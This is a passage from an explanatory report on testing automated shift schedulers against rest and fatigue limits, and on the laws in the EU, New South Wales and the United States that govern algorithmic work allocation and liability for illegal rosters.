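The result applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. If the 3,000 rosters cover randomly chosen weeks of the year, about 58 will include the night when the clocks go forward. Finding no breaches in those 58 suggests only that the breach rate for that week is below about 5%, so testers should check rare but predictable events directly, as edge cases, rather than wait for them to turn up at random.

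### A legal week that should fail

The trucker's 21.5-hour cycle is a good test case because the legal check should accept it and the fatigue check should reject it.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *49 CFR 228 Hours of Service Regulations* compares working on a cycle shorter than 24 hours to jet lag from flying east, as if the trucker crossed two or three time zones every day. SMART Union's *Start time variability contributes to fatigue accidents* suggests that reducing variation in start times could improve safety.

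A simple fatigue check could reject any roster in which sleepiness during a shift reaches 0.67, the two-process model's threshold for falling asleep. The table continues the trucker's week into his fourth shift, from Wednesday night to Thursday morning, using the same two assumptions about sleep.

| Time | Sleepiness with 8 hours of sleep per rest | Sleepiness if he falls asleep at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
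| Wed 22:30, start of shift | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Thu 04:00 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Thu 06:30 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Thu 10:00, end of shift | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Under the second assumption, he sleeps only about two and a half hours before this shift. He reaches 0.67 at about 02:40 and stays above it for the remaining 64% of the shift. If he sleeps eight hours in every rest, he stays below 0.67 at work all week, although he reaches 0.65 at 05:00 on Saturday. A fatigue check that assumes eight hours of sleep would therefore accept the roster.

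He is unlikely to sleep that long during the day. If he sleeps 6.4 hours in each rest, like the daytime sleepers in the laboratory, and falls asleep an hour and a half after his shift ends, he is slightly above 0.67 at the end of Friday morning's shift. He crosses it again at about 3 a.m. on Saturday and stays above it for the last 18% of that shift. An allowance of 20%, like the railroads', would let both shifts pass.

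The firm should therefore run the fatigue check with several realistic amounts of sleep and have a person review any roster that fails at any of them. The 0.67 level is illustrative and has not been tested as a safety threshold.

Counting night shifts can back up the model. Five of the trucker's shifts in a row include time between 2 and 6 a.m., while American airline pilots may normally work only three such duties in a row. A program that applied the pilots' limit would reject the roster regardless of any assumptions about his sleep.

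### Running beside the old system

In a parallel run, the new scheduler produces rosters while people continue to work the old ones. Planners compare the two and look into every large difference. They may discover that the old planner never gave one worker a night shift before his hospital appointments, and that nobody had entered this as a rule.

The parallel run should last longer than the longest period that any limit covers. If a limit averages hours over four weeks, two weeks of parallel rosters cannot test it. A run that ends before the Christmas rush or the summer holidays will miss the weeks when scheduling is hardest.

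After that, the firm can try the new rosters in one depot or ward, with the old system ready to take over again. This step relies on workers' fatigue reports. *FTA Standards Development Program* (Staes, Godfrey and colleagues, 2022), a review of fatigue and medical fitness in American public transport, found that robust reporting programs encourage employees to speak up.

The release has to cover enough shifts to reveal a change. Suppose workers reported fatigue on 2% of shifts under the old system and the new rosters double that rate. Over 50 shifts, the firm would expect two reports instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 500 shifts, it would expect 20 instead of 10, which would rarely happen by chance. But reports may also increase because the firm has just started asking for them, so it should begin collecting them several weeks before the switch.

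### When the scheduler is ready

The firm should write its acceptance criteria before testing begins, because a manager with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The following are proposals:

1. The scheduler issues no roster with a planned breach in any test. A single one stops the release.
2. In simulations with realistic delays, fewer than 1% of duties run past a limit.
3. A named person reviews every legal roster that fails the fatigue check, then changes it or records why it can stand.
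4. On days when no legal roster exists, the scheduler leaves work uncovered, lists that work and alerts someone with the authority to cancel it.

The second criterion needs a margin for chance. If 3,000 independent duties produce 29 overruns, the observed rate is just below 1%, but the true rate could easily be above it. With 20 or fewer overruns, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The firm should also count overruns for each worker, since a low average can hide a night crew that runs late every week.

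The 1% ceiling is a judgment about risk. An extra half hour matters less in a bookshop than in a cockpit, and a firm may want a lower ceiling for duties that end at night or before a long drive home.

For the fourth criterion, the firm needs a rehearsed plan. Before launch, it should choose a day on which too few people are available, let the scheduler report the shortage and have the duty manager go through the response. The rehearsal could reveal problems such as a standby list that includes people who have already worked that day.

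### Who should test, and what they should keep

A software vendor can test its own product, but it does not know what a customer has agreed with its staff or how reliable the customer's records are, so the customer has to run its own tests. The people in charge of the tests should not have bonuses that depend on the launch, and nobody who built the scheduler should write the checker. A lawyer can approve the expected answers to the edge cases, and experienced planners and night workers can suggest situations that have gone wrong before.

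Under the passenger-rail rule, each railroad tests its own schedules, so it has some room to choose the model that suits it. The rule partly compensates for this by requiring railroads to try in good faith to reach agreement with crews and unions on the analysis, the measures against fatigue and everything they send to the agency. If they disagree, the workers can file their own statement, which the agency has to consider.

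That right is of little use if workers cannot repeat the test. To do so, their union needs the limits in plain language, the assumed sleep and commuting times, and the rosters that failed, with names removed. It should also be able to submit its own test cases. It does not need anyone's sleep data or medical history.

A regulator also needs to know which version of the software the firm tested. The rail regulation approves FAST as issued on July 15, 2009, and FAID version 2 from September 2007, and railroads must get approval for any other version. This prevents unnoticed changes, but it can keep railroads using models based on old science. The agency expects nobody to submit a new model in the next three years.

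A firm can rerun its tests automatically whenever someone updates the scheduler, the checker, the fatigue model or the rules. For each version, it should record the test rosters and expected answers, every failure and its correction, and the name of the person who approved the release. Without these records, an investigator looking into a fatigue accident two years later could not tell whether the scheduler had changed since the firm tested it.

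## What does the law require of firms that schedule by algorithm?

An hours-of-service rule applies to a roster whether a person or a program drew it up. Some newer laws address the software itself. Most of these require firms to look for risks, tell workers how automated decisions are made, or let someone else examine the software, but set no numerical limit that a programmer could turn into a constraint.

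| Law | Limit on work | Duty to assess risk | Right to inspect or contest | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Ban on undue pressure, no number | Yes | Yes | Four of 27 states met the deadline |
| New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act | None | Yes | Unions may inspect | Passed, but no start date by mid-2026 |
| EU AI Act | None | Mainly for software providers | Employers must inform workers | High-risk duties first set for August 2026, delay proposed |
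| California SB 947 | None | No | A person must check some decisions | Starts July 2027 |
| California warehouse quota law | No quota that prevents breaks | No | Workers may see their quota and speed data | In force since 2022 |
| US trucking coercion rule | Backs up the hours limits | No | Drivers may complain to the regulator | In force since 2016 |

### What European platforms owe their couriers

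The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, covers companies that use automated systems to organise work such as deliveries and taxi rides. Article 12 requires them to evaluate the risks of these systems, including accidents and mental or physical strain, and to introduce suitable protection. They must not use the systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their health.

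A platform whose algorithm keeps shortening delivery times, as happened in China, would have to treat the speeding this encourages as an accident risk. But the directive does not set delivery times or limit how many hours a courier may ride, so a court would have to decide when pressure becomes undue.

Article 12's safety duty covers only people with an employment relationship, but the rules on personal data, human oversight and explanations also cover self-employed couriers. The directive therefore makes it easier to prove employment. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the courier is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

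This presumption may matter more for fatigue than Article 12 does. A courier who counts as an employee normally comes under the Working Time Directive's limits on daily rest and weekly hours. The Platform Work Directive cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that stand-by time counts as working time if it significantly restricts what a worker can do. Time spent waiting for orders may therefore count towards the weekly limit.

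Couriers can ask the platform to explain an automated decision and to review the more serious ones. The platform has up to two weeks to reply, which is too long to help someone whose shift starts the next morning. Workers' representatives can act earlier because, before using a system, the platform must tell them the main factors in its decisions and how much each one counts. They can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The expert could point out, for example, that the dispatch algorithm ignores hours already worked.

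### Safeguards that can get in the way of rest

Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict or suspend a courier's account. Legislators wanted to stop software from firing people, but the rule could also apply to an app that logs couriers off after 12 hours, because that restricts their access. Such a limit works best when no one can be persuaded to waive it. The article probably doesn't cover a short, predictable break, but national laws could remove the doubt by exempting automatic rest limits.

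The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, train them, give them the authority to overrule those decisions, and protect them from being fired for doing so. Human oversight is useful when the software assigns too much work, but in English hospitals the software gave the warning and managers dismissed it. People with the authority to overrule a scheduler should not be allowed to override a legal rest limit.

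Article 7 bars platforms from collecting personal data while a person is neither offering nor performing platform work, which would seem to rule out tracking a courier's sleep. It also bars their automated systems from processing data to infer a person's health or psychological state. It is unclear whether this second ban covers predicted alertness scores. A count of hours worked is legally safer and harder to misuse.

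Another provision lets couriers have each platform they ride for send the data generated by their work directly to a third party, free of charge. A union or public agency could use this data to add up a courier's hours across several apps, but only if the courier requests the transfer.

### Four countries on time

EU states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported that three states had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), while eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* by Stawiska (2026) puts the final count at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists with the other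 three.

In the remaining 23 countries, couriers generally cannot enforce the new duties against a private company until a national law exists. The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but the process is slow. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a 2019 directive on whistleblowers.

Older laws apply in the meantime. In 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully gave riders less access to shifts after they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. A system like that discourages tired people from staying home. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

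### A safety duty in New South Wales

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has a new duty that covers every business that allocates work through a "digital work system", not only platforms. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) defines such a system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The solver in the control-room example would count as an algorithm.

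Under section 21A, a business must ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that the system's allocation of work does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the allocation leads to:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable performance metrics;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination.

The list does not mention fatigue or rest, but night shifts that leave too little time to sleep would still fall under the general duty, because they endanger health even when the workload is ordinary.

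Union officials who hold an entry permit and suspect a breach of safety law will be able to demand help inspecting the system. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* explains that officials must give at least 48 hours' notice, but no more than 14 days'. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770, which a large employer could easily afford.

Most of the Act cannot start until at least a month after the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, publishes guidelines on these inspections. The regulator must consult the public before publishing them, and by mid-2026 it was still unclear when a draft would appear. A firm should therefore check whether section 21A has started, but the older general duty to keep workers safe applies either way.

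### The AI Act and the Quality Jobs Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI at work as high-risk, including allocating tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A learned scheduler that gives the hardest shifts to people who rarely refuse them would fit that description. A solver that follows rules written by people may not count as AI, even if its roster is more exhausting. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on an OECD survey, that most of the tools firms use to manage workers are not AI.

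The Act requires more of the software's provider than of the employer. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, Pape (2026) summarises the employer's duties as telling workers before using a high-risk system and ensuring human oversight. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. An employer should therefore check the amended text before assuming that the duties already apply.

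The Commission has also promised a Quality Jobs Act for ordinary employment, but had not published it by December 7, 2026. That day, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that publication was due on December 15 and that trade unions were already asking the Commission to rework it. In July, the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) outlined plans to make automated decisions more transparent and reduce excessive monitoring. It also mentioned extreme heat, but not the pace of work or rest between shifts. Once published, the Act will still be a proposal that the European Parliament and national governments have to negotiate.

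### Quotas, discipline and coercion in the United States

American laws tend to target particular abuses. California's warehouse quota law, which took effect in 2022, comes closest to a constraint that a programmer could use. Large warehouse employers must give workers their quotas in writing and may not enforce a quota that prevents them from taking meal and rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Workers who think their quota prevents any of these can ask for a copy of the quota and 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota and some other states have passed similar laws.

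To apply the law, a scheduler has to calculate the quota from the time left after breaks. If an item takes 20 seconds at a safe pace and a ten-hour shift includes an hour of breaks, the quota can be at most 1,620 items. A quota of 1,800 would leave no time for breaks. The law does not say what pace is safe, so the scheduler needs another source for the 20-second figure.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, limits how employers use automated systems to discipline or fire workers, including those who fall behind (SmarterArticles, *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on such a system for these decisions. If they rely on it primarily, a person must corroborate its output first. The law does not stop software from setting an exhausting pace, and a manager who checks only the software's own productivity figures may simply confirm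 them.

A companion law, AB 1883, bans workplace AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect neural data. It may affect headbands that detect drowsiness from brain waves, so an employer that wants to use them for safety needs legal advice.

In trucking, a federal rule forbids carriers, shippers, receivers and freight brokers from threatening or punishing drivers who refuse a trip because it would break the safety rules, including the hours limits. The driver must state the objection and can complain to FMCSA. Another federal rule forbids carriers from scheduling a run that a driver could complete only by speeding, which applies directly to scheduling software that assumes empty roads.

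An automated dispatcher can have the same effect as a threat, even if nobody makes one. Suppose a driver declines a load because she has only two hours left under the legal limit, and the software lowers her acceptance rate and offers her fewer loads the next week. She has lost work for obeying the law, but it may be hard to prove that anyone meant to punish her. A carrier can avoid the problem by leaving refusals based on hours or fatigue out of the acceptance rate.

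### Too vague, or already covered?

Unions and many labour lawyers want stronger rules for all employers, not just platforms. The law professors Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unfair schedules or unreasonable targets. They want employers to assess a system's risks before and during use, suspend it if it is harmful, and bargain with workers over its design. In a statement carried by industriAll Europe, Esther Lynch, head of the European Trade Union Confederation, argued that promising to enforce existing rules "just does not cut it".

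According to Pape, BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, thinks job quality in Europe is generally good and warns that excessive rules could harm competitiveness. In New South Wales, many commentators argued that the general safety duty already covered algorithms. Business groups objected most to union inspections, which they feared would expose emails, payroll and personnel files. Parliament removed "software" from the definition to address part of that concern, but the opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election.

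The argument that existing New South Wales law already covers algorithms is probably right, but it weakens the complaint about cost. If employers already had to assess how their software allocates work, the new duty adds little expense. The objection to inspections is stronger, though the guidelines could address much of it by limiting inspections to the rules, test results and rosters with names removed.

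Vague legal wording causes problems for both workers and employers. Six eight-hour night shifts in a row can satisfy the basic European limits, although researchers recommend no more than three. Under a general safety duty, a worker would have to show that this roster is unreasonable, perhaps after an accident, and the employer cannot be sure in advance that it is acceptable. A fixed limit of three consecutive nights would clearly prohibit the roster, but it would not address delivery deadlines or a fast picking rate.

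A regulator could combine numerical limits with the general duty by publishing the limits as guidance. A firm that stays within them would know what the regulator expects, and a firm that exceeds them would have to show that its roster is just as safe. Mallesons suggests that existing codes on fatigue management may already help employers interpret the New South Wales duty.

### Who answers for an illegal roster

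Suppose a vendor's program discards each worker's history at midnight on Sunday. The employer installs it without testing it, and a manager approves a roster in which Ana finishes a night shift at 07:00 on Monday and immediately starts a day shift.

The employer has the duty to provide rest, so it answers to Ana and to the labour inspectorate. That duty does not pass to the vendor when the employer buys the program, or to the manager when she gives her approval. In New South Wales, section 21A likewise places the duty on the business that uses the system. For platforms that hire couriers through another company, the Platform Work Directive requires states to ensure equal protection, where appropriate by making both companies liable. If both are liable, a courier could claim the full amount from either one.

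The vendor may still have to pay. If the contract promised that the program would check rest across weeks, the employer can try to recover its losses from the vendor. If the program counts as high-risk AI, the vendor also has duties under the AI Act. If Ana crashes on the way home, she may be able to sue the vendor directly in the EU, where new liability rules for products put on the market after December 9, 2026 treat software as a product. She would have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the vendor could not reduce what it owes her by blaming the manager.

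Blaming the vendor would be difficult, however, if the program worked as described and the employer had switched off the rest check or set a low penalty for failing it. If the program flagged the short rest and the manager dismissed the warning, the employer would remain liable and the manager might face disciplinary action. Australian safety law requires workers to take reasonable care and company officers to exercise due diligence, so individuals there can be prosecuted too.

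A manager who saw only a finished roster with a green tick had little chance of noticing the error. Investigators therefore need to know what the screen showed her, which settings the employer had chosen and which version of the program was running. The employer's contract with the vendor should guarantee access to those records, set a deadline for updating the program when the law changes and require the vendor to report known faults. Its confidentiality clauses should not prevent the employer from showing the program's rules to an inspector or a union.
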